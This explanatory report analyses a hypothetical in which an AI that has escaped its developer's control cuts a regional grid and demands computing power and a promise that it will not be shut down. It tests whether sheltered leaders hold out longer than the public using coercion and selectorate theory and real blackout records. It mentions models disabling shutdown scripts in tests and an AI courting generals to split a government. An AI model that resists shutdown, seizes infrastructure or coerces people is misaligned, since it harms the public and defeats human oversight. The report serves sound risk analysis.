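# Who suffers in a blackout and who decides: would protected leaders resist an AI's coercion longer than the public wants?

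## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Coercion means making someone act by threatening harm, or by continuing harm until they comply. Governments coerce one another with bombing, blockades and sanctions, and criminals coerce companies by locking their computers and demanding money. Researchers who study advanced AI have raised the possibility that an AI system could one day coerce a government. Cutting off electricity would be an obvious way to do it, since heating, water, payments and hospitals all depend on power. The people who would suffer most in a blackout are mostly not the people who would decide how to respond, which might change how long a government resists.

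In a hypothetical case, an AI system has escaped the control of the company that built it, and nobody has found all the computers it runs on. In January it disrupts a regional grid that serves four million people. It then demands that the government give it a large block of computing power in a data centre and publicly promise that nobody will try to shut it down. It will let the power come back once it has both.

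By the third night of the blackout, tenants on the upper floors of tower blocks have no heat or water, because both depend on electric pumps. A woman who needs an oxygen machine is on her last battery. The hospital has a generator and fuel for four days. The president's office and the army's headquarters also have generators, and they get fuel first. The tenants cannot accept the AI's demands, but the president can if the cabinet agrees. The generals have no formal vote, but they could refuse to call off their search for the AI's computers, and the chief executive of the data centre controls access to the machines. These people are the decision-makers, because a concession needs their agreement.

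Parts of this scenario come from the literature on AI risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would have a strong incentive to stop anyone switching it off, almost whatever its goals, and that it could break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. The scenario may not require an AI that powerful. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, classify losses of control over AI by how much damage they cause and how hard that damage is to stop. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers events that cause great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps with heavy losses. The blackout fits this category because the AI would have little leverage if engineers could quickly shut it off, and no need to bargain if it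 already had permanent control.

### Coercion and brute force

Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished coercion from brute force, which is taking what one wants. If the AI could seize the data centre and keep it, the president's opinion would not matter. The AI makes threats because it needs people to do things, such as connecting machines and abandoning a search. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, stresses that coercion leaves the last decision with the victim, even when the victim is much weaker.

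Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting, and compellence is a threat meant to make someone act. The AI in the scenario attempts both, since "do not shut me down" is deterrence and "hand over the computers" is compellence. Compellence is usually harder, partly because everyone can see the victim submit. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who put compellence's success rate at about 35 percent, though that figure calls for some caution. Most targets of compellence do not give in, so a government that sits out a blackout may only be doing what governments usually do. Its resistance is evidence of a gap between leaders and the public only if the public wanted to give in sooner.

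In this report, a concession means giving the coercer some or all of what it demands. Holding out means refusing to concede while the harm continues. A response can fall between the two, as it would if the president offered half the computing power but no promise.

The harm must also be avoidable. Schelling insisted that victims must believe complying will end the pain, because otherwise they have no choice to make. Mueller, in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for US Air Force strategists, likewise writes that a threat encourages compliance only if the target recognises that the harm depends on its own behaviour. An AI that has escaped control seems likely to have trouble meeting this condition. People would have little reason to trust its word, and the computing power it wants could make its next threat stronger. Someone in a freezing flat might well refuse to comply for these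 reasons.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The *blackout cost* is the harm a person or group suffers while the electricity is off. The *concession cost* is what a person or group loses if the government meets the demand. A tenant might be less safe living alongside a stronger AI, and the president's losses might include office and power.

The *risk to a leader's own office* needs separate treatment because it can come from either choice. A president could lose office for conceding, for example by publicly promising never to switch off a hostile AI, or for holding out while a city freezes. The first risk is part of the concession cost and gives the leader a reason to hold out, while the second comes from a prolonged blackout and gives the leader a reason to concede.

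Mueller gives a formula that shows how such costs combine. On his account coercion should succeed when complying, net of its costs, looks better than resisting, with the outcomes of successful and failed resistance weighted by their probabilities. A stripped-down version fits the blackout. Let *b* be the blackout cost a person still expects to bear if the government refuses, *c* the concession cost, and *P* the chance that resistance succeeds, meaning that the power returns without a concession. Conceding now costs *c*. Holding out costs *b* if it works, and *b* + *c* if it fails and the government has to give in anyway. The person prefers to concede when

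*c* < *P* × *b* + (1 − *P*) × (*b* + *c*),

which simplifies to

*b* > *P* × *c*.

Conceding makes sense when the suffering it would avoid (*b*) is greater than the chance of keeping what the coercer wants by holding out (*P*), multiplied by what that is worth (*c*). Only the days of blackout still expected count towards *b*, not those already past. For a decision-maker, the condition becomes *b* + *h* > *P* × *c*, where *h* is the expected loss of office from letting the blackout continue.

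The two cases below use invented numbers, and in both, resistance has an even chance of success (*P* = 0.5). In the first, the AI makes the demands already described. In the second, it secretly asks for permanent access to every citizen's medical and bank records, which would harm the public a great deal and the president very little.

| Demand | Person | Cost of holding out (*b*, plus *h* for the president) | Concession cost (*c*) | *P* × *c* | Prefers to |
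|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and a public promise | Tenant | 30 | 20 | 10 | concede |
| Computing power and a public promise | President | 2 + 3 = 5 | 40 | 20 | hold out |
| Secret access to records | Tenant | 30 | 80 | 40 | hold out |
| Secret access to records | President | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 | 2 | concede |

Each row compares one person's losses only with that person's other losses, so nobody has to decide how many cold nights for a tenant are as bad as a president losing office. The president has the same generator in both cases, but the government holds out longer than the tenants want in the first and gives in sooner than they want in the second.

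Here, "too long" and "too soon" mean only longer or sooner than the public prefers. The public could be making a terrible mistake if it wants to concede to a hostile AI, and a president who stubbornly resists for selfish reasons could still be right.

The literature on coercion gives more support to the idea that protected leaders hold out too long than to the idea that they give in too soon. Biddle, summarising research on bombing, writes that leaders who care enough about the thing in dispute will often let their people suffer if that keeps the regime in power. Schelling gives an example from 52 BC, when the Gauls whom Caesar was besieging in Alesia sent out of the town the people too old or infirm to fight. These people begged the Romans to take them as slaves and feed them, but Caesar's guards turned them away. The case for leaders giving in too soon rests more on inference. Mueller lists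 having little to lose by complying among the things that help coercion succeed. If only the leaders have little to lose, the coercer may easily win concessions that harm everyone else.

### Hurting people and removing the means to resist

Strategists also separate punishment from denial. Punishment inflicts harm until conceding looks better than refusing. Denial attacks the government's ability to resist successfully, so that refusing looks pointless. One blackout can do both, as Mueller says most uses of force do. It punishes people by leaving their flats cold, and it also works as denial if it silences the radios of the teams hunting for the AI's computers or stops the laboratory that is trying to disable it.

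In the inequality above, punishment raises *b* and denial lowers *P*. A generator keeps *b* low for its owner, but it doesn't raise *P* if the hunt for the AI has collapsed. Sheltered leaders should therefore be hard to punish but no harder than anyone else to convince that they have lost. Schelling describes something close to this in London in 1940. The German bombs were pure violence to the people under them, but to Churchill's government they were a source of inefficiency, since they disrupted transport and made people late for work or afraid to go.

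The record of air war is at least consistent with this. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape restates the findings of his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*, which covered 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He found that successful coercion most often worked through denial, and that punishing civilians rarely if ever worked. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, scholars often found Pape's categories too mechanistic, and Mueller objects that his case against punishment rests on disputes where the stakes were extremely high. Punishment might be more effective when the demand is smaller.

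Pape's result is also hard to use here because his explanation does not depend on leaders having shelters. He assumes that once a serious dispute has begun, states want to win it because victory serves their other aims, and a whole nation could feel that way. Punishment could fail because the leaders did not feel it, or because both leaders and public thought the cause was worth the pain. We cannot tell which from a count of failed bombing campaigns. Pape also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which threaten more punishment than any state could accept.

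### Two questions and what they assume

The scenario raises two questions. Does protection from a blackout make governments hold out longer than their publics would choose? And can a coercer split the deciding group by threatening or rewarding particular members?

The second question arises because a government is made up of people with different things to lose. Mueller criticises strategies that treat the adversary as a single actor rather than a set of competing interests, each of which may respond differently to the same pressure. Schelling, retelling Herodotus, gives an example of pressure that reached the people in charge directly. Athenian exiles and their Spartan allies had besieged Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, on the Acropolis. He had a strong position and plenty of food and drink, and Herodotus thought the besiegers would soon have gone home. Then the besiegers caught the defenders'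 children being smuggled out of the country, and the defenders agreed to leave Attica within five days.

An AI could look for a similar opening, or make an offer instead of a threat. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that a misaligned AI might approach foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them achieve world domination. It could make the same kind of offer to an ambitious general or to the chief executive of the data centre.

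A "yes" to the first question rests on three assumptions, any of which may be false. One is that leaders are actually protected. A generator keeps the president warm, but it does not heat the homes of the soldiers outside, and its fuel runs out. Protection also has to cover more than electricity, as Hippias found.

Leaders can resist longer than the public wants only if the public wants to concede. Schelling observed that European wars before Napoleon were largely the business of monarchs, and that people who lived on disputed land worried more about their crops than about who ruled them. Later wars involved whole nations, whose people had their own reasons to fear defeat. A blackout caused by a hostile AI might be more like these later wars. Mueller adds that disputes tend to seem more important as they go on and lives are lost. If the tenants come to hate the AI more with every cold night,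 the president may be doing what they want by holding out.

The last condition is that leaders do not answer to the public. Schelling wrote that making a war hurt people serves a purpose if those people have some influence on whether it continues. In the notation above, accountability turns the tenants' *b* into the president's *h*. If angry tenants can remove the president, a blackout threatens the president even if it never reaches the palace. Selectorate theory, which models whose support a leader needs to stay in office, offers a way to work out how strong that link is. Where the link is weak, or where the police can suppress protest, the generator matters more.

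No AI is known to have held infrastructure hostage. In February 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) described loss of control as a hypothetical state and stated that hard evidence of AI's potential for it did not yet exist, although it also collected warning signs, such as models that disabled shutdown scripts in tests. The paper predates that summer's incidents with AI agents. Those incidents are relevant to what such systems can do but are little guide to how a government would respond to a blackout. The evidence on both questions is therefore indirect and comes from formal models, statistics on economic sanctions, surveys of people living under pressure, attacks on power grids, Cuba's blackouts, ransomware, and tests and incidents involving AI systems.

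## Who still has electricity when the grid fails

In the scenario, the president had a generator and priority access to fuel. Records from real shortages partly support the assumption that leaders keep their electricity, though those who keep it are often unexpected.

### How operators choose whom to cut

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. When there is too little power, operators switch off some areas to keep the rest of the grid working, which engineers call load shedding. Operators usually can't switch off individual homes, so they switch off circuits, each of which is a line from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. They keep a list of priority circuits, such as those that feed hospitals, and leave these on for as long as they can. They rotate outages among the other circuits.

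On 15 November 2026, explosives damaged transmission towers in Huila, in southern Colombia. The Rio Times' *Colombia Blames Attack for Southern Blackout* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom, reported that three days later the neighbouring department of Caquetá still had rationing in three-hour blocks, while hospitals, water plants and prisons had continuous supply. Operators had restored some power through Nariño, but a second attack on 24 November damaged that route too. According to Infobae's *Los ataques terroristas a la red eléctrica mantienen a Putumayo y Caquetá* (2026), the governor of Caquetá said that the city of Florencia at times had only four hours of electricity a day, and that clinics, hospitals, prisons and crowded public places had priority. Parts of the department had no electricity for three days.

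The Colombian authorities prioritized buildings by their function, not their occupants' status, so even prisons were on the list. The national government was protected mainly by its location in Bogotá, well outside the blackout. President Abelardo de la Espriella promised that the state would not bend to terrorism. Officials had named no suspect and reported no demand, so the case is evidence about who loses electricity but provides little evidence about who would concede.

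The official figures also don't show which households have power, or for how long. On the evening of 25 November, the grid operator XM was supplying 24 of the 60 megawatts it expected Caquetá to need, or 40 percent, and 57 percent of expected demand in Cauca and Nariño. According to Infobae's *Persisten cortes de energía en cinco departamentos tras atentado* (2026), XM warned that these percentages were not shares of households. Supplying 40 percent of demand could mean that everyone has power for part of the day, or that some people have it all day and others have none.

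A place on the priority list helps only while operators control the switches and have electricity to distribute. If an attack cuts off a whole substation, every circuit it feeds loses power, including the hospital's. An AI that had broken into the control system could also switch off the priority circuits first. The hospital and the president would then depend on whatever backup power they had on site.

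### Ministers' homes and rich neighbourhoods

South Africa's long power shortage shows a more direct kind of privilege. In July 2022, journalists asked why the cuts were sparing the Bryntirion Estate in Pretoria, where the president and many ministers have official homes. *Areas around Union Buildings spared from load shedding ‘by default’* (IOL, 2022) reports a city spokesman's explanation that the estate shared a substation with the Union Buildings, the seat of government, which was exempt. Nearby embassies and ordinary homes were spared too. In Cape Town, according to the public works department, only the president's and deputy president's houses kept their power, and ministers lost theirs like their neighbours.

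By October the government was giving a different reason. A spokesman for another department said ministers' official residences were exempt as "national key points", and the headline of IOL's *No load shedding at ministers’ residences* (2022) attributed the exemption to ministers' need to be available around the clock. This does not fully match what officials had said about Cape Town in July. The Pretoria exemption may have begun as an unintended result of the wiring, which officials later defended as policy.

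The state also paid for backup power. *National Assembly Question No. 78* (2023), a written reply from the Ministry of Public Works and Infrastructure to an opposition member of parliament, put spending on alternative power since June 2019 at 2 million rand for ministers' homes in Pretoria and about 5 million for deputy ministers' homes. The ministry had spent nothing on alternative power in Cape Town, and nothing on alternative water supplies in either city. A minister in Pretoria could therefore have electricity and still run out of water if the pumps stopped.

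The opposition Democratic Alliance called it scandalous that the estate was exempt from power cuts when some hospitals were not, and demanded that ministers face the cuts too. A protected supply reduces the harm a leader suffers in a blackout, *b*, but it could raise the expected loss of office, *h*, if voters can see who still has electricity.

Texas is a useful comparison because wealth, as distinct from political office, seems to have done little to protect people from losing power. During the winter storm of February 2021, more than 4.5 million customers lost power, largely because operators cut supply to keep the whole system from collapsing. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) compared satellite images from the storm with a year of earlier ones to find places that had gone unusually dark, then matched these with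 census data for areas of mostly fewer than 2,000 people. About 33 percent of people in the areas with the largest minority populations lost power, against 18 or 19 percent in predominantly white areas. The share varied little by income, from 22 to 24 percent. In regressions that adjusted for factors such as snow and location, richer areas were somewhat more likely to lose power, and wealthy areas with large minority populations were the most likely to.

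Shah and colleagues did not claim to know why. Having a hospital, fire station or other critical facility in the area cut the chance of an outage by only about 16 percent, too little to explain the racial gap. The size of that gap depends on the method. An earlier version of the analysis, published by the Rockefeller Foundation, put the risk in areas with large minority populations at more than four times that in white areas, while the 2023 article gives a range of 1.5 to 3 times. A separate study, described in the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*, found that Black households' odds of going a full day without power were 1.7 times those of white households. These findings don't cover governors or generals, who are too few to show up in census areas. Still, they make it risky to treat "elites" as a single protected group, because a rich family in Houston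 may own a generator but did not reliably live on a favoured circuit.

### Night lights in North Korea

The closest thing to a measurement of a regime sheltering its own centre comes from North Korea, where the state decides who gets electricity and publishes almost no data. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (Lee, 2016) used satellite images of the country at night from 1992 to 2013, dividing the map into 47,820 squares, each about a mile across. It also built an index of sanctions that rose by one when other countries tightened a type of sanction and fell by one when they eased it. The index fell from zero in 1992 to −10 by 2003, then climbed to 4 by 2010.

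The basic equation is

ln(light*ᵢₜ*) = α + β*Dᵢsₜ* + μ*ᵢ* + δ*ₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*.

In this equation, light*ᵢₜ* is the brightness of square *i* in year *t*, *sₜ* is the sanctions index, and *Dᵢ* equals 1 if the square is in a particular kind of place, such as Pyongyang. μ*ᵢ* accounts for permanent differences between squares, and δ*ₜ* accounts for anything that changed everywhere in a given year, including changes of satellite. When the place is Pyongyang, β is how much the gap between it and the rest of the country grows with one more sanction.

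Lee's main estimate was that each sanction widened the gap by 1.9 percent. That is small, but the sanctions index rose by 14 points between 2003 and 2010, which would compound to a gap about 30 percent wider. The country's average brightness barely changed with sanctions, so sanctions seem to have shifted light from some places to others. Like Pyongyang, manufacturing cities gained relative to other places, by about 1 percent per sanction. Sinuiju, the main trading hub on the Chinese border, gained more than 10 percent because China was not enforcing the sanctions.

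Migration to the capital is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because North Korea restricts it and newcomers would probably have settled on the outskirts. Lee found that the centres of Pyongyang and the provincial capitals brightened most. Compared with land more than 25 kilometres out, each sanction brightened the inner 5 kilometres by 4.1 percent, the next 5 by 2.7 percent, and the ring from 10 to 25 kilometres by 0.68 percent. Lee concluded that the ruling elites were shielding themselves.

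I̶t is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is thinner than 47,820 squares might suggest.

The index has one value a year for the whole country, so the estimate rests on 22 annual readings, and anything else that favoured Pyongyang in the same years would look like an effect of sanctions. The older satellites that Lee relied on also blur light across boundaries and miss faint light. In *Measurement errors in popular night lights data may bias estimated impacts*, Kim, Gibson and Boe-Gibson (2024) found that light at the Kaesong industrial zone fell by 50 percent after the zone closed in 2016, while the older type of data showed a far smaller and less certain drop. Such errors could make Lee's figure for Pyongyang too small or too large.

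Even perfect images would not show who benefits inside a lit district. Light in Pyongyang could come from a general's flat, a hospital or street lamps outside a block with no power. Lee found no effect of sanctions on light in areas with major military bases, but could locate the bases only by city or county, and armies may hide their lights. The study supports the claim that a regime under pressure can favour its capital, where its leaders live alongside many people with no say in its decisions.

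### How long the protection lasts

A generator supplies power only until it runs out of fuel or breaks down. Some sites can keep power longer with a microgrid, a local network that has its own power sources and can run separately from the main grid. The Society of American Military Engineers describes one at Los Alamitos, a base in California, that combines solar panels, batteries and diesel generators. Its controller detects when the public grid fails and automatically switches the base to the microgrid, as it did in a real outage in January 2025. In a long outage, the base can run on solar power and batteries, and use the diesel generators when those aren't enough.

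Most American military bases depend heavily on the same grid as everyone else. Dale Marks, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in March 2026 that 98 percent of the Defense Department's electricity comes from outside its bases (Conger 2026, *Managing Disaster at the US Department of Defense*). That figure describes normal supply, not how much the bases could generate in an emergency. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos 2026), which draws on a literature review and 26 interviews, reports that people assume every base has enough backup, but that staff do not check the equipment often and some missions have no working backup at all. Interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and bases have reasons to keep quiet about them.

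US law requires critical military missions to have electricity at least 99.9 percent of the time by the end of the 2030 fiscal year, which allows under nine hours of failure a year. The Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that the Defense Department was falling short. Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian (2026) write in *Electricity demand is rising* that no federal or state rule obliges a utility to restore power to a base before an ordinary customer. Dockery manages the US Navy account at Schneider Electric, which sells energy equipment, so he has an interest in bases buying more of it, but the three describe specific outages. Twelve of the fifteen military installations in Texas lost power for several days in the 2021 storm. After a typhoon hit Guam in May 2023, the island's utility needed a week to restore about a quarter of supply, and Andersen Air Force Base ran its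 relief flights on its own generators and fuel reserves.

California has exempted agencies essential to national defence from rotating cuts since 1980. The exemption covers shortages but does not give a base priority for repairs after a storm. If the AI damages equipment, the exemption may therefore not protect the generals from the resulting blackout.

Fuel deliveries need roads, drivers and working pumps at the depot. Phones need powered masts and exchanges, whose backup batteries and generators eventually run out. A president with heat and light could still lose contact with the teams hunting the AI, which would greatly reduce the chance of resisting successfully (*P*).

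### A command site with 30 days of fuel

This example, again with invented numbers, shows how the gap between a protected group and the public could change. Suppose a blackout lasts six weeks, and a command site has 30,000 litres of diesel, burns 1,000 litres a day and gets no deliveries. Living conditions get a score from 0 (normal) to 10 (life-threatening), based on heat, water, food and medical care. The public's score rises as stocks run down, then levels off. The site's occupants score 1 until their fuel runs out, then the same as the public.

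| Week | Public | Occupants | Gap this week | Total gap from this week to the end | Guard and family outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 23 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The fuel runs out two days into week 5, so the occupants' score for that week averages two days with fuel and five without. Their advantage is greatest in week 4, then falls sharply.

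The fifth column matters more for the decision, because *b* counts only the hardship still to come. Occupants who expect a six-week blackout know that bad weeks are coming, so their reasons for conceding move towards the public's well before the generator stops. If they expect the power back after three weeks, they face a total of 3 points against the public's 17, and the limit on their fuel makes effectively no difference. A coercer therefore gains little from a long blackout unless the people inside believe it will outlast their fuel, and one fuel delivery could change their minds.

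The last column averages the conditions of a guard inside the site with those of a family at home. From the first week the guard is worse off than colleagues without relatives outside, and by week 4 the difference is large. Leaders may also have families outside, but they can more easily bring them in. The site could take in everyone's relatives, but if that raised fuel use by half, a 30-day supply would last 20 days. Halving the site's normal use would make the fuel last 60 days, but it would mean switching off equipment that the occupants may need to govern.

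The protected circle depends on guards and technicians. Many would surely stay at their posts, but there are no data on how often they would leave to look after their families. In Colombia, the energy minister said soldiers would need about three days to check the damaged sites for mines before repair crews could enter, and the crews would then need about three more to put up emergency towers. People doing such work during a long blackout may return each night to homes without power.

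Leaders are protected from a blackout, though some better than others, and the protection weakens over time. In a crisis of days or a few weeks, a president with a tested generator has much less personal reason to concede than a tenth-floor tenant without electricity. In a longer crisis, the president depends on fuel deliveries and on staff whose own homes have no power.

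## Models of when a protected leadership holds out

Besides guards and fuel deliveries, leaders need ministers, generals and other allies to keep them in office. These allies could replace a leader whose handling of a blackout hurts them. The pressure a blackout puts on a leader therefore depends partly on how many allies the leader needs and on what those allies would lose by changing sides.

### Why a small coalition stays loyal

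Selectorate theory is an influential model of this relationship. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a country with *N* residents, of whom *S* have some say in who leads and make up the selectorate. The leader needs the support of *W* of them, who form the winning coalition. The selectorate in a modern democracy is the electorate, while in an autocracy it may be the people whose military rank or party membership lets them install or remove leaders, and the coalition is often a small group of powerful people.

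The leader controls a budget, *R*, and can spend it on private goods, which go only to the coalition, or on public goods, which reach everyone. The leader keeps whatever is left. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of $1,000 that could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. A coalition of 10 would rather divide the money and take $100 each. In a coalition of 100, each share would be $10, so members would prefer the public good. In a blackout, repairing the grid is a public good and diesel for ministers' homes is a private one. The smaller the coalition, the more reason the leader has to buy diesel.

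A contest for power begins when the leader names a coalition and offers it a mix of goods. A challenger then makes a rival offer to another coalition, which must include at least one of the leader's supporters, and the selectorate chooses between them. The challenger can promise to spend the whole budget at once, but he can't convincingly promise his recruits a lasting place, which the leader's supporters already have. Until he takes office, nobody knows whom he will prefer to work with, so each member of the selectorate has the same chance, *W*/*S*, of joining his permanent coalition.

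Suppose the budget is 1,000 a year, *W* is 100 and *S* is 10,000, and ignore public goods. If the leader hands out everything, each supporter gets 10 a year. A supporter who defects can get at most 10 from the challenger in the first year, followed by a 1 percent chance of a permanent place. Let *g* be the leader's yearly payment to each supporter, and let δ be the weight supporters give to next year compared with this one. A supporter stays loyal if

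*g* / (1 − δ) ≥ *R*/*W* + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (*W*/*S*) × *g*.

The left side is the value of being paid every year from now on. The right side is one large payment from the challenger, plus a small chance of regular payments afterwards. If δ is 0.9, the lowest payment that keeps a supporter loyal is about 1.01, so the leader could hold the coalition together for 101 a year and keep 899. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders with small coalitions can use such a surplus as a reserve for hard times. This is speculation, because no leader in their model ever loses office.

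A blackout that halved the budget would shrink this reserve, but it would also leave a challenger with less to offer. The challenger can offer more if he can promise to end the blackout by conceding, because supporters would then get their share of the full 1,000. The table shows the least the leader must spend each year in each case.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Budget of 1,000 | Budget of 500, for leader and challenger alike | Budget of 500, but challenger would restore 1,000 |
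|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 101 | 50 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 503 | 251 | 503 |

The leader can afford the payments in every case except the bottom right, where the shortfall is just 3. With δ at 0.9, the budget would have to fall by about 90 percent before a challenger who promised to concede could win. Patient supporters cost less to keep because a secure place is worth more to someone who values the future. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this result surprising. Supporters who come to doubt that the regime will survive the winter have less reason to wait, and a leader would then have to pay them much more.

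The calculation also assumes that supporters would lose nothing from the concession itself. If meeting the AI's demands would remove them from their positions, they would find the challenger's promise to concede less attractive.

In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) questions another assumption, that a leader's current supporters are sure of their places. Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein all purged people close to them. When supporters are as unsure of their future under the leader as under a challenger, the leader loses the advantage and has to match the challenger's best offer. In the example above, the cost of keeping the coalition would rise from 101 to all 1,000. A president who responded to a blackout by arresting suspected traitors in the cabinet could therefore make the remaining ministers easier to win over. Supporters can also lose their security quickly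 without a purge. Zeilberger's example is Hosni Mubarak, whose supporters' prospects changed in less than a month before he fell in Egypt in 2011.

If the tenants in the dark tower blocks are outside the selectorate, the basic model gives them no way to remove a leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the threat of revolution in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In their model, a leader can respond to that threat by restricting freedoms that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly, or by giving the public more. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

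### How well the theory has survived testing

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2005; first published 2003) tested the theory on data from many countries in *The Logic of Political Survival*. They claimed that most of the apparent effects of democracy come from the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found the argument appealing but objected that the book's statistical technique produced omitted variable bias. By leaving out other features of democracy that affect the results, the analysis could have credited their effects to coalition size.

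The theory's creators replied in the same issue. They accepted the criticism of their technique but reported that coalition size still mattered in new tests designed to separate it from other elements of democracy. The exchange weakens the book's original results but does not refute the theory.

Winning coalitions are also hard to measure because nobody can count their members directly. The original index gave each country one of five scores, based on features such as whether the military ruled and how openly people competed for the top job. Two of the theory's creators have since built a more detailed index from a larger database of expert ratings. Even with better ratings, it is often unclear who belongs to the selectorate in a one-party state. If a leader depends on 20 people and the selectorate is a central committee of 200, a defector has a 10 percent chance of a place in the next coalition.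 If the selectorate is instead a party of five million, the chance falls to 0.0004 percent. The theory predicts more loyalty in the second case, but an outsider may not be able to tell which case applies.

The model also gives every supporter the same weight. In a blackout, the person who runs the grid's control room could matter more than half the cabinet does, and the leader could not easily replace that person. Selectorate theory gives a plausible reason why an autocrat's allies might tolerate a long blackout, but it can't predict how many weeks they would tolerate it.

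### Political bias and break-even times

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) instead compares a leader's potential gains and losses with the country's. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by their share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country. A general who would win glory from a war while others bore the losses has a bias above 1. A politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

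In their model, the leader of country *j* wants to attack country *i* when

*B* × *p* × *G* × *wᵢ* > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × *wⱼ*.

*B* is the bias, *p* is the chance of winning, and *wᵢ* and *wⱼ* are the two countries' wealth. The winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth, and the war destroys a fraction *C* of each country's wealth whoever wins. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, both countries have wealth of 100, each has an even chance of winning, *G* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.1. The expected gain from attacking is then 20 and the expected loss is 30, so an unbiased leader does not attack, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 does.

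When neither leader is biased and both can make binding promises, the two countries can always avoid war, though one may have to pay the other, because war destroys wealth and peace leaves more to divide. Strong bias can make agreement impossible even when both sides know each other's strength exactly. A long standoff over a blackout therefore need not result from anyone's mistake.

This idea can be adapted to a government under coercion by dividing the leadership's share of the losses from conceding by its share of the losses from the blackout. If the result is above 1, the leadership has more reason than the public to hold out, and if it is below 1, it has less.

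Suppose a blackout costs society 100 a week, of which the winning coalition bears 1. Meeting the demand would cost society 400, of which the coalition would bear 60. Assume for now that resistance is certain to succeed eventually (*P* = 1), so the only cost of waiting is the blackout itself. Society does better by conceding if it expects more than 4 further weeks without power (400/100). The coalition's break-even point is 60 weeks (60/1), which is 15 times as long because it bears 15 percent of the concession cost but only 1 percent of the blackout cost.

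Conceding to a different demand could harm society by the same 400 but the coalition by only 2. The coalition would then prefer to concede if it expected the blackout to last more than 2 further weeks, so it would give in before society wanted to.

| Who decides, and under what conditions | Blackout cost per week | Concession cost | Break-even (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100 | 400 | 4 |
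| Coalition, demand that threatens it | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Coalition, demand that barely affects it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coalition, threatening demand, with unrest that adds 4 a week in expected loss of office | 5 | 60 | 12 |
| Coalition, threatening demand, with fuel for 4 weeks | 1, then 10 | 60 | 9.6 |

The last two rows show that the 60-week figure is fragile. It depends on a coalition that suffers almost nothing. A modest risk of removal cuts it by four-fifths, and running out of fuel cuts it even more. In both cases the coalition still holds out longer than society would, but by weeks rather than a year.

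The chance of successful resistance changes the break-even times but not their ratio. If *P* is 0.5, society's limit falls to 2 weeks, and the coalition's limits in the second and third rows fall to 30 weeks and 1 week. Two groups with the same information about the search for the AI can therefore disagree just as sharply when the search is going badly.

All these limits count the weeks of blackout still expected. People who learn on the first day that repairs will take until April may want to concede that evening, but people who hear every Friday that engineers need three more weeks may support resistance all winter. How long a government holds out therefore depends on how its forecasts change, which the table leaves out. The public and the coalition disagree only when the expected blackout falls between their limits, which is 4 to 60 weeks for the threatening demand and 2 to 4 weeks for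 the other demand.

### Governments that deepen the hardship

In the models so far, the government has little influence over how much the public suffers. But some governments under economic sanctions seem to have made conditions worse on purpose. *Targeting Autocrats* (Oechslin 2013) offers an explanation, using a model of an autocracy whose opponents impose sanctions to bring about democracy.

Citizens in the model earn more when the state provides good public services, such as roads and courts, and the ruling elite decides how much to provide. Sanctions make a revolt more tempting, because they would end once the regime fell. But a revolt also disrupts public services while it lasts. People stay quiet as long as

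β × (*V*ᴅ − *V*ʀ) ≤ ln [*X* / (*X* − χ)].

The left side is what people would gain, starting in the next period, from living in a democracy instead of under the current regime, and β is the weight they give to that period. On the right, *X* is the level of public services and χ is the amount a revolt would knock out. The logarithm reflects an assumption that losing a given sum hurts poor people more than rich people.

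If services are at 100 and a revolt would knock out 60, people who revolt temporarily lose 60 percent of their income. If the elite cuts services to 75, the same revolt leaves only 15, an 80 percent loss. Poorer citizens also have more to gain from democracy, but in Oechslin's model their fear of losing what little they have grows faster, so the elite cuts services just far enough to prevent a revolt.

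This strategy reduces the elite's tax revenue, since it makes the economy poorer. The elite leaves voluntarily if comfortable exile becomes available and ruling has become unpleasant enough. If exile becomes permanently unavailable, the elite holds out indefinitely. Those imposing the sanctions then lift them, because they care at least slightly about the citizens and the sanctions can no longer achieve anything.

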